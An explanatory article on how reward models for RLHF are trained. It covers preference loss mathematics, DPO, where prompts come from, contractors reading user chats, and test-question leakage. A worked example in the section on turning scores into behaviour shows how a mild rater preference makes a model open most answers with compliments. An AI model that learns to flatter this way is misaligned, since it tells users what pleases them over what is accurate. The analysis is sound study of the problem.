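# Training data for reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: prompts, rankings, and harmful or misleading examples

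## How a reward model learns from ranked answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it to turn a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. People called annotators read two or more answers to the same request and mark which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any answer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

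Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to modern neural networks. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. OpenAI later used the method to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow many kinds of written instructions. The core procedure has changed little, but it is now one of several methods used after a model's initial training on web text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with revisions up to November 2026, places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Alongside these other methods, human preferences mostly shape style and the subtler qualities that are hard to quantify.

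### The three stages

InstructGPT is still the standard example because Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) documented each step in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with GPT-3, which could continue a text but had no particular tendency to do what a user wanted.

The first stage was supervised tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the requests or conversations the model must respond to). GPT-3 then learned to imitate these demonstrations.

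The next step was to train the reward model. For some 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked several answers generated by the models, and each ranking was split into pairs. A preference pair consists of one prompt, two answers and a label marking which answer is better. The preferred answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". The reward model was a language model whose last layer, which produced probabilities for the next word, had been replaced with one that produced a single number.

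In the last stage, the tuned language model, now called the policy, wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

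Reward models learn from comparisons because it is hard to write down a rule for scoring answers. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough approximation may satisfy the rule without satisfying the person. "A helpful answer" is at least as hard to define. Demonstrations avoid the problem only where someone can perform the task, whereas a comparison only requires a person to recognise the better result. Christiano and colleagues also considered absolute numerical scores, but in some of their domains people found comparisons easier to give, and the comparisons were equally useful for learning what people wanted. They used a separate reward model partly because a person cannot watch everything a system does in training. The systems in their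 study learned from human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions.

A comparison records one person's judgment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts preference labels with the labels in a mathematical dataset, noting that annotators work under instructions and time pressure, may reasonably disagree, and may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Any method of turning these choices into scores has to allow for disagreement.

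### From a comparison to a score

The usual method comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that a higher score makes an answer more likely to win a comparison without guaranteeing it:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

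Nobody observes the hidden scores, so the reward model has to find numbers that make the recorded choices probable. Training does this by minimising a loss, a measure of error, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here log is the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected answer 1, the gap is 1. The model therefore assigns a probability of 0.73 to the annotator's choice, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Training will widen the gap a little.

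If the label is reversed and the scores stay the same, the answer with the score of 1 becomes the chosen one, the gap becomes −1, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The strength of the pull on the scores equals the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not occur, which was 0.27 under the original label and is 0.73 under the reversed one. The reversed pair therefore pulls about 2.7 times as hard, in the opposite direction. This ratio is e raised to the size of the gap, so at a gap of 3 a label that contradicts the model's scores pulls about twenty times as hard as one that agrees with them. This is efficient when the labels are right, because training concentrates on the model's errors, but a mistaken label that contradicts the scores pulls just as hard as a correct one would.

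The two pulls also determine where the scores settle. Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 73 prefer A. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, each of the 73 labels for A pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.27, each of the other 27 pushes them together with a force of 0.73, and the totals cancel. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose A, not how much better A is. A typo that every annotator notices can produce a wider gap than a factual error that only half of them catch. When each pair has only one label, as is common, the same balancing happens across pairs that the network represents similarly.

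The InstructGPT results suggest that a reward model can predict annotators' choices about as well as the labels permit. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained each reward model on data from four of them. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%, close to the rate at which annotators agreed with each other.

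### Scores without a zero point

The loss depends only on the gap between two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the worked example makes them 102 and 101, but the gap is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. The constant added can differ from one prompt to the next without changing the loss, because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition.

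The reward model learns which of two answers is better, but not whether either is acceptable. A pair of sound medical answers, one clearer than the other, can carry the same label and yield the same loss as a pair of dangerous answers, one slightly less dangerous. Lambert points out that the chosen answer, meaning the one an annotator preferred, is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

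Developers set a zero point for the scores after training. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0. This makes the scores easier to work with, but a single shift for the whole dataset doesn't set a quality threshold for any particular prompt. Because one network scores the answers to every prompt, it may well give bad answers low scores on all of them, but the loss doesn't require this.

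Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, studied a common procedure in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score, even when all of them are poor. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers returned more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that a flawed scorer overrates.

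Rho and Lee changed the labels so that annotators could reject every answer. Rejection has a fixed score of 0, and the probability of choosing an answer is its exp(r) divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(r) over all the answers. With scores of 2 and 1, an annotator would choose the better answer 67% of the time, the worse one 24% and neither 9%. With scores of −1 and −2, the figures are 24%, 9% and 67%. The ordinary pairwise loss treats these two cases as identical. With the extra option, a score above 0 means the answer is probably acceptable for that prompt. Rho and Lee report 70% fewer unacceptable answers when the system may withhold an answer that fails this test, though their work centres on a narrow task, the sentiment of film reviews. They also note that an existing dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had offered annotators a "neither response is valid" label, but its makers dropped those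 examples before training.

### From scores to behaviour

Policy training does not simply maximise the score. The reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it learned from, so the objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and the number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known exact solution to this problem. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

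(probability under the starting policy) × exp(reward / β)

This follows from dividing the objective by β and rearranging it, which gives a term that the policy cannot affect minus the distance between the policy and the distribution just given. That distance is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical.

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt multiplies all of these quantities by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. Policy training therefore needs only relative scores. Because it also gets only relative scores, it moves the policy towards the best answers the starting model would have written, even if those answers are bad.

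The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in how often the policy gives an answer. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers open with a compliment to the user, and these answers score slightly higher than the rest but are otherwise the same. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy behaves as follows.

| Score advantage of a compliment | How often annotators would prefer it | Share of answers with a compliment after training |
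|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 99.6% |

In the third row, exp(0.5 / 0.1) is about 148, so odds of 1 to 99 become odds of 148 to 99. Annotators who favour compliments 62% of the time have thus produced a model that includes them in most of its answers. The figures describe the result of perfect optimisation, which a real run only approaches. They also depend on β relative to the scores. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, which would make the effect stronger for the same scores.

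Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, call the formula an "exponential tilt" of the starting policy and show that if the rewarded traits are independent of one another, the tilt separates into one factor per trait. Any trait that happens to go along with the chosen answers gets its own factor, so training can reinforce compliments without anyone intending it. Because the formula multiplies existing probabilities, an answer that the starting policy would never write stays at zero. Bhalla and colleagues think that if a behaviour is too rare after supervised tuning, it is almost impossible to teach at this stage without damaging the model.

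Many experiments on preference data skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues. They rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward is β times the logarithm of an answer's current probability divided by its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, so the expression can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry loss. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with larger updates when the model has the pair in the wrong order. DPO needs no scoring network and generates no new answers during training, so it takes little compute to train the same model on two versions of a dataset and compare the results. A known weakness is that the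 loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. Lambert describes runs in which both answers become less probable, the rejected one more so, which may make the model more likely to write something that appears in neither.

### Prompts, answers and labels

With either method, what the policy learns from people comes through the preference dataset, the collection of pairs. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the process that generates such a dataset as a product of three probabilities:

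P(prompt) × P(two answers, given the prompt) × P(label, given the prompt and the answers)

Each factor corresponds to a choice in building the dataset, and each can go wrong independently. The prompts determine which kinds of request the human judgments cover. For instance, more than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, so its reward model had to extrapolate for almost every other language.

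Labels can record a preference only for features that differ between the answers being compared. Movva and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the two answers to each prompt either both express secular values or both express traditional ones. The labels cannot show which outlook annotators prefer, because no pair contrasts the two. Movva and colleagues call the differences that do occur within pairs the dataset's "measurable preferences".

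The labels then determine which side of each difference the reward model learns to score higher. The features that predict which answer wins are called "expressed preferences", and they may not match the reasons an annotator would give or the qualities a developer wanted. In the worked example, reversing the label trained the reward model toward the opposite preference, even though the prompt and both answers stayed the same.

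## Where the prompts come from

A developer needs prompts for a model to answer before anyone can compare the answers. Contractors can write them, or the developer can take them from its own product's logs, internet forums, public collections of chats, existing test sets or another language model. The source determines which kinds of prompt the dataset covers. It can also bring in unwanted material, including users' personal details and questions from the tests that researchers later use to grade the model.

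### Prompts from contractors

OpenAI had a bootstrapping problem when it built InstructGPT. It wanted to collect instructions from its customers, but they rarely wrote any for GPT-3, which did not reliably follow them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked contractors for three kinds of prompt:

- **Plain:** any task the contractor could think of, as long as the tasks were varied.
- **Few-shot:** an instruction with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets and the right label for each.
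- **User-based:** a task modelled on the uses people had described when they joined the waiting list for OpenAI's programming interface.

To protect the applicants in the user-based group, a separate contractor first turned their applications into vague task descriptions that left out anything specific to one applicant.

In the InstructGPT data, contractors' prompts were longer than customers' prompts and less often contained sensitive content. In the demonstration set, the median contractor prompt was 324 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the median customer prompt was 67. The worked examples in contractors' prompts probably account for much of the gap. They also inflated the number of contractor prompts, because Ouyang and colleagues made several training prompts from one instruction by swapping the examples around. Contractors supplied 89% of the demonstration prompts,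 and annotators found sensitive content in 0.9% of that set. Customers supplied 80% of the reward model's prompts, and annotators found sensitive content in 6.9% of those. The labelling scheme changed during the project, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that people paid to invent tasks seldom think of the awkward requests that real users make.

Contractors still write prompts, often in specialist fields. *Anthropic被曝雇1000名人类工程师训练Claude Code* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider, describes a project with about 1,000 software engineers at the data company Snorkel AI. They write prompts for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and choose between the code that two models produce. Two of the engineers said that a task pays $280 and takes about an hour. A dataset built this way will contain plenty of professional programming,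 but only tasks short enough to finish in about that time.

The scale of such work has also grown. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) cites a rare public figure from a company risk report, 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. That is about 4,000 times the number of prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, though an exchange need not include a comparison and one conversation may contain many exchanges.

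### Prompts from a product's users

Once OpenAI had a model that followed instructions, it could collect prompts from customers. The first InstructGPT model, trained only on demonstrations, went into beta in early 2021. Customers tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. They supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, and contractors wrote the other 6,623. All the prompts for the final reinforcement learning stage came from customers.

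Contractors sorted the customers' prompts by use. The examples below paraphrase fictional ones that Ouyang and colleagues published in place of real prompts.

| Use | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear at the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
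| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | "start with where" |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Answer a question about a supplied story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the course titles in a table |

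Raw logs are repetitive because a customer may send the same template many times with different text in the middle. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took no more than 200 from any one user. The average customer contributed 5.35 prompts to the reward model's training set. They put all of each user's prompts into only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the model was never tested on prompts from a user whose other prompts it had trained on.

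OpenAI also filtered personal data out of the training prompts. To obtain consent, it showed users an alert each time they switched to an InstructGPT model, saying that it might train future models on their prompts. It left out data from customers who had built the model into their own products, partly because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. This made the collection more defensible but narrower, since it included people experimenting with a model and missed those using a finished product. The 96% share of English came from an automatic language classifier, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or more because the classifier made mistakes.

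Logged prompts often lack the context needed to understand them. Annotators marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. They were told to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, but they could not ask the user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that annotators might misread what the user meant, in which case the label records a preference about a slightly different request.

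### Contractors reading ChatGPT conversations

Much less is documented about how OpenAI uses customer prompts now than about how it used them for InstructGPT. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read conversations from ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million users. The investigation drew on leaked instruction guides, internal messages and real prompts. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several answers from ChatGPT.

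Contractors do not see the username, but they may see a whole conversation, sometimes with a "user memories summary" above it that describes what the person has used the chatbot for in the past. In some cases the summary includes where the person may live. These details can help an annotator work out what an ambiguous prompt means, but they also make the user easier to identify. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share what they had written. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably had no idea contractors were analysing their conversations.

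OpenAI told 404 Media that a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, processes conversations before contractors see them. In its description of the filter, OpenAI warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, and that it may remove too much or too little when context is limited, especially in short texts. The filter should catch a phone number more reliably than a story about a small workplace that any colleague would recognise. Contractors must escalate tasks that contain personal information, according to their guide, and OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

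According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), 404 Media asked OpenAI to show where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after the article appeared, when it pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have switched on the relevant setting, and said that it removes account identifiers first.

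OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules on which conversations they may train on. OpenAI's are in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic introduced its current policy in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and gives more detail in *Is my data used for model training?* (2026).

| Type of conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | May train on them unless the user opts out | Trains on them if the user allows it |
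| Business accounts and programming interface | Does not train on them by default | Consumer setting does not apply |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Does not train on them | Does not train on them |
| Chats the user has rated with a thumbs up or down | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |

Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its usage policy. Users who allow training agree to have their data kept for five years.

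Neither company's page on training mentions that people may read the chats. By December 2026, however, OpenAI had stated on a separate page about data handling that authorised staff and service providers may access content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. OpenAI also asks users there not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed.

Removing names from prompts may not be enough to satisfy European law. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's highest court held that an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data. The court assessed this duty from the collector's point of view, so on Constantin's reading it does not matter whether a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt. The case was not about chatbots, and a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's notices were adequate.

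Other companies face the same problem. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reported that contract workers reviewing conversations with Meta's chatbots saw private details, including users' real names.

These rules exclude business conversations by default, so consumers' requests are overrepresented in the data compared with real use. Conversations that users rate can be included even if those users have otherwise opted out, and people probably rate an answer more often when it has pleased or annoyed them.

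### Forum posts and public chat logs

Researchers outside the large companies have no product logs, so they use public material. Some of the earliest large preference datasets came from forums, where a question serves as the prompt, the replies as the answers and readers' votes as the labels. Stanford Human Preferences drew on online forums, and Stack Exchange Preference drew on a network of question-and-answer sites best known for programming. Liu, Zeng and colleagues note in *Skywork-Reward* (2024) that Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 on about 1.5 million public pairs and 1.4 million of its own, and that a substantial part of the public data came from Stack Exchange.

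Forums over-represent topics with active communities. The posts are also written for other people, so they may ask for personal experience, which a language model doesn't have, or refer to earlier parts of a thread that the dataset leaves out.

Public chat logs are closer to what people ask an assistant in practice. ShareGPT contains about 90,000 conversations, up to April 2023, that ChatGPT users chose to share. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a website where visitors try and compare models. WildChat-1M is about the same size and contains conversations up to April 2024 from a free chatbot whose users agreed to have their chats published.

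People who share a conversation or visit a site to compare chatbots aren't typical users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public datasets as skewed towards more casual use. Anthropic can compare these datasets with its private logs, but it also has an interest in offering researchers an alternative, which was the purpose of the pilot project described in the paper.

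The date of a log matters as well, because people ask for what they think a model can do. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used both ShareGPT and WildChat to build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset for NVIDIA. They suspect that ShareGPT's users kept their non-English requests fairly simple because the models of the time handled them poorly. If so, training a reward model on these prompts does little to prepare it for the harder requests people make of newer systems.

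Chat logs also include the original chatbot's replies. Wang and colleagues didn't want ChatGPT's text in their dataset, so they had other models rewrite the earlier replies in each conversation. The user's messages stayed the same, so a message such as "make the second one shorter" may now follow a reply that has no second item. Wang and colleagues also removed profanity, harmful or illegal content and personal data, using software and manual checks.

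### Benchmarks and model-written prompts

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are a ready source of prompts. Many come with correct answers, so a developer can label a pair automatically. But benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark. Ouyang and colleagues reported that question answering and classification made up only about 18% of their customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

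To test how much the source of the prompts matters, "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" compares a GPT-3 model trained on contractors' demonstrations with versions trained on FLAN and T0, two collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. On customers' prompts, annotators preferred the FLAN model to the demonstration-trained model 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning can't explain the difference, because none of the three models was trained with it. But the training sets differed in their answers as well as their prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

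The cheapest prompts come from language models. Chat models are trained on conversations in which a special marker shows where each user message begins. Magpie, a method used for several open datasets, gives a model only this marker, and the model writes a message of the kind a user might send, then an answer to it. Repeating this hundreds of thousands of times produces a dataset without anyone writing or donating a prompt.

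These prompts reflect what the model has learned to expect from users, and developers decide which to keep. Liu and colleagues took the highest-scoring 30% of Magpie's mathematics pairs, 30% of its programming pairs and 10% of everything else. Half of the pairs they kept were about mathematics, compared with 1.8% for brainstorming and 1.3% for creative writing. In InstructGPT, whose categories do not match these exactly, generation and brainstorming accounted for more than half of customers' requests. The Skywork mixture suits a reward model meant for reasoning but provides little evidence about what people like in a story.

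### What open reward models train on

Open reward models generally train on mixtures of these sources. The Skywork collection became one of the most widely used, partly because it was small. Liu and colleagues built it by cutting about 378,000 pairs to 81,973. Reward models trained on it scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test, than the same base models trained on Preference 700K, an earlier mixture more than eight times the size.

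| Part of the Skywork collection | Pairs | Share | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | 73% | Written by Llama models |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | Part of a set designed to counter biases such as a preference for length |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | Mostly from ShareGPT |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | Adversarial requests for safety training |

HelpSteer3, by contrast, takes its prompts from real users and its labels from people. Of its 40,476 comparisons, 46% cover general requests, 22% programming, 20% languages other than English and 12% science and mathematics. The general and scientific prompts come from WildChat, and the rest from ShareGPT. Wang and colleagues balanced the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity and sampled the ShareGPT prompts by language. The programming part covers 14 languages, with Python at 38%, and the multilingual part covers 13,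 with Chinese at 30%.

Earlier datasets already mixed prompts from many sources. One example is UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset whose labels come from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues list its prompt sources together with those of two other 2023 datasets, HelpSteer and Nectar. The combined list includes ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the benchmark collection FLAN, and two sets of trick questions, TruthfulQA and FalseQA. UltraChat and Evol-Instruct contributed model-written prompts. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, contributed prompts from conversations between crowdworkers and an early assistant, including some attempts to provoke harmful answers.

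Later projects have mostly recombined this material. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, pooled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their main models on 26 million of them. They removed duplicates only where the conversation and both answers were identical, so the same prompt can appear many times with different answers, and the pool may contain far fewer than 40 million distinct prompts. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

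*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model that writes out the differences between two answers before choosing one. The training data included about 109,000 pairs from the original Skywork collection, HelpSteer3 and two smaller sets for mathematics and programming. Both larger sources include ShareGPT prompts, so this reward model, published in November 2026, still learned partly from questions people asked ChatGPT before April 2023.

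Far less is known about commercial datasets. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. One reason is that data companies' default contract terms often prohibit buyers from releasing the data. For the leading commercial models, the public record consists of help pages, leaks and occasional figures such as Anthropic's 133 million exchanges. None of these includes a breakdown of the prompts like the one Ouyang and colleagues published in 2022.

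### How test questions leak into the training data

Because prompts are heavily reused, some training prompts are likely to appear in the tests too. A reward model trained on a test question may score well on it without having learned anything that applies to new questions. The Skywork collection is a documented case of this overlap.

After Liu and colleagues first released their dataset in 2024, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts from one of the Magpie datasets seemed to overlap with the RewardBench test. The overlap was accidental. Llama 3.1 405B had written the prompts, and the RewardBench team suspected that the model had seen the test's questions during its own training and reproduced them when inventing user messages. RewardBench had taken some of its questions from older tests, which contained prompts from popular training datasets such as Alpaca. The same questions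 could therefore pass from a training set into a test, and then through a language model into another training set.

Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between training and test prompts with a script that looks for runs of 7 to 13 words that appear in both.

| Dataset | Training prompts flagged | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
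| Skywork, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, corrected version | 445 | 460 |

Liu and colleagues corrected the dataset by deleting every flagged pair that came from the Magpie dataset at fault. This removed 92% of the flagged training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only about a third. The remaining matches were scattered across the other sources, and Liu and colleagues thought they were probably harmless. Some may well be coincidences, since two unrelated programming requests can both begin "Write a Python function that takes a list of".

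They then retrained their two reward models on the corrected data. The scores should have fallen if the leak had inflated them, but the smaller model's average rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the deleted pairs had expressed preferences at odds with those that RewardBench tests. This is plausible because only the prompts had leaked, and the training pairs had their own answers, with labels from another reward model. However, the gains are small, and they did not examine the deleted pairs closely enough to confirm the explanation.

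The case therefore shows that prompts leak easily, but not that leakage always raises scores. Leakage would be more dangerous if the test's answers and labels came with the prompts. For their 2025 collection, Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with an opening prompt from any of their seven benchmarks. They then ran a stricter check for shared runs as short as five words, covering the answers as well as the prompts. Even this check can miss a question that a model has paraphrased.

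The other remedy is to change the test. RewardBench 2, released in 2025, uses new prompts collected from people instead of reusing old ones. Existing reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, but it was also designed to be harder, so the drop can't be read as a measure of leakage.

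## How answers are generated, paired and ranked

For each prompt, a developer needs at least two answers to compare. It must choose which models generate them, which ones to pair and how to record the judgment. These choices limit what a reward model can learn, however careful the annotators are.

### Where the answers come from

The simplest method is to give one model the same prompt several times. The model picks each word partly at random, so its answers differ. Ouyang and colleagues built most of InstructGPT's comparisons from answers by models trained only on demonstrations, and some from answers by models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

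Anthropic improved the answers while it was collecting comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers first made about 86,000 comparisons of answers from a lightly adapted language model. Anthropic trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to select the answers for the next 54,000, typically from 16 drafts. For the last 22,000, crowdworkers talked to policies that Anthropic retrained roughly once a week on the newest data.

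Answers from one model may all share a mistake that no label can correct. Sampling from many models gives more variety. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues used 17 models, from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to a Nemotron model with 340 billion, and took the two answers to each prompt from different models.

A developer can also deliberately create a specific difference between two answers. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives the example of asking a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer then asks the same model for a goldfish poem without that rule. The developer pairs the two poems under the stricter prompt and marks the one that follows the rule as the chosen answer. The pair trains the model to follow this kind of instruction, and nobody has to read the poems.

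### Why developers prefer on-policy data

Developers generally prefer on-policy data, meaning pairs whose answers come from the model being trained or a close relative of it. Lambert explains that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely than people in other branches of reinforcement learning, where the data for each update must come from the latest version of the policy.

A reward model scores the policy's answers, so the most useful labels are on answers like the ones the policy produces. Those answers change as the policy trains. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored highly. Such pairs are harder to judge, and the dataset contained few very good answers. They updated the policy weekly, which added more of these answers to the dataset.

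DPO tunes the policy directly on the pairs, changing the probabilities of the answers in the dataset. If the policy would almost never write those answers, this may have little effect on the ones it does write. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a version of DPO that draws each new batch of answers from the current policy instead of using a fixed dataset.

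*CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, compares training a model on its own answers with training it on another model's. EuroLLM-9B came out ahead in 10 of 14 test settings after training on its own answers. When it trained on aya-3B's answers instead, with everything else unchanged, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. Poor data is an unlikely explanation, because aya-3B came out ahead in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own answers.

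However, a model's own answers are not always the best training data. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) used DPO to train small models on answers from several sources. For each of 60,000 prompts, they drew five answers from one source, scored them with an existing reward model and paired the best with the worst. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to a GPT-4 model's, corrected for length.

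| Source of the answers | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| The model itself | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 19.4% |

Llama 2 learned most from its own answers. The much smaller Llama 3.2 model learned more from the answers of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 than from its own. Llama 3 8B's answers count as on-policy in Lambert's looser sense, but Gemma 2 is an unrelated model. On-policy data therefore seems a good default, especially when the alternative is data from a model that writes very differently, but a small model may learn more from a stronger model's answers.

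### A pair teaches only the difference

If two answers are equally polite, the label on the pair contains no information about politeness. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this using the number of bold section headings in an answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
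|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number of headings it used towards three. Training it on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two pushed the number far beyond anything in the data, until the model turned almost every word into a heading. The pairs showed that more headings were better, but not how many were enough. When both answers in a pair had three headings, almost nothing changed.

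Real answers differ in many ways at once, and only some of the differences are ones the developer wants the model to learn. Huang and Goyal tried to measure how much of the difference within a pair is useful. Their score, the distance-calibrated reward margin or DCRM, is

DCRM = (sigmoid(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + probability gap + 1)

The reward gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, according to an existing reward model. The edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. The probability gap is the difference between the log probabilities that the starting model gives the two answers. For the same reward gap, DCRM is lower when the answers differ more in these other ways. With a reward gap of 1, the numerator is 0.23, so DCRM is about 0.0023 if the edit distance and probability gap add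 up to 100, and about 0.0005 if they add up to 500.

Datasets with a higher average DCRM tended to produce better models. The correlation with improvement was 0.59 on the benchmark used in the table of answer sources, 0.49 on a second benchmark and only 0.20 on a third, which tests longer conversations. Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to choose new pairs from answers they already had. This raised Llama 3.2's result from 22.8% to 24.8% with pairs of its own answers, but made almost no difference to Llama 2. Choosing pairs only for how similar the answers were lowered Llama 2's result from 22.4% to 14.8%, because it removed useful differences as well as irrelevant ones.

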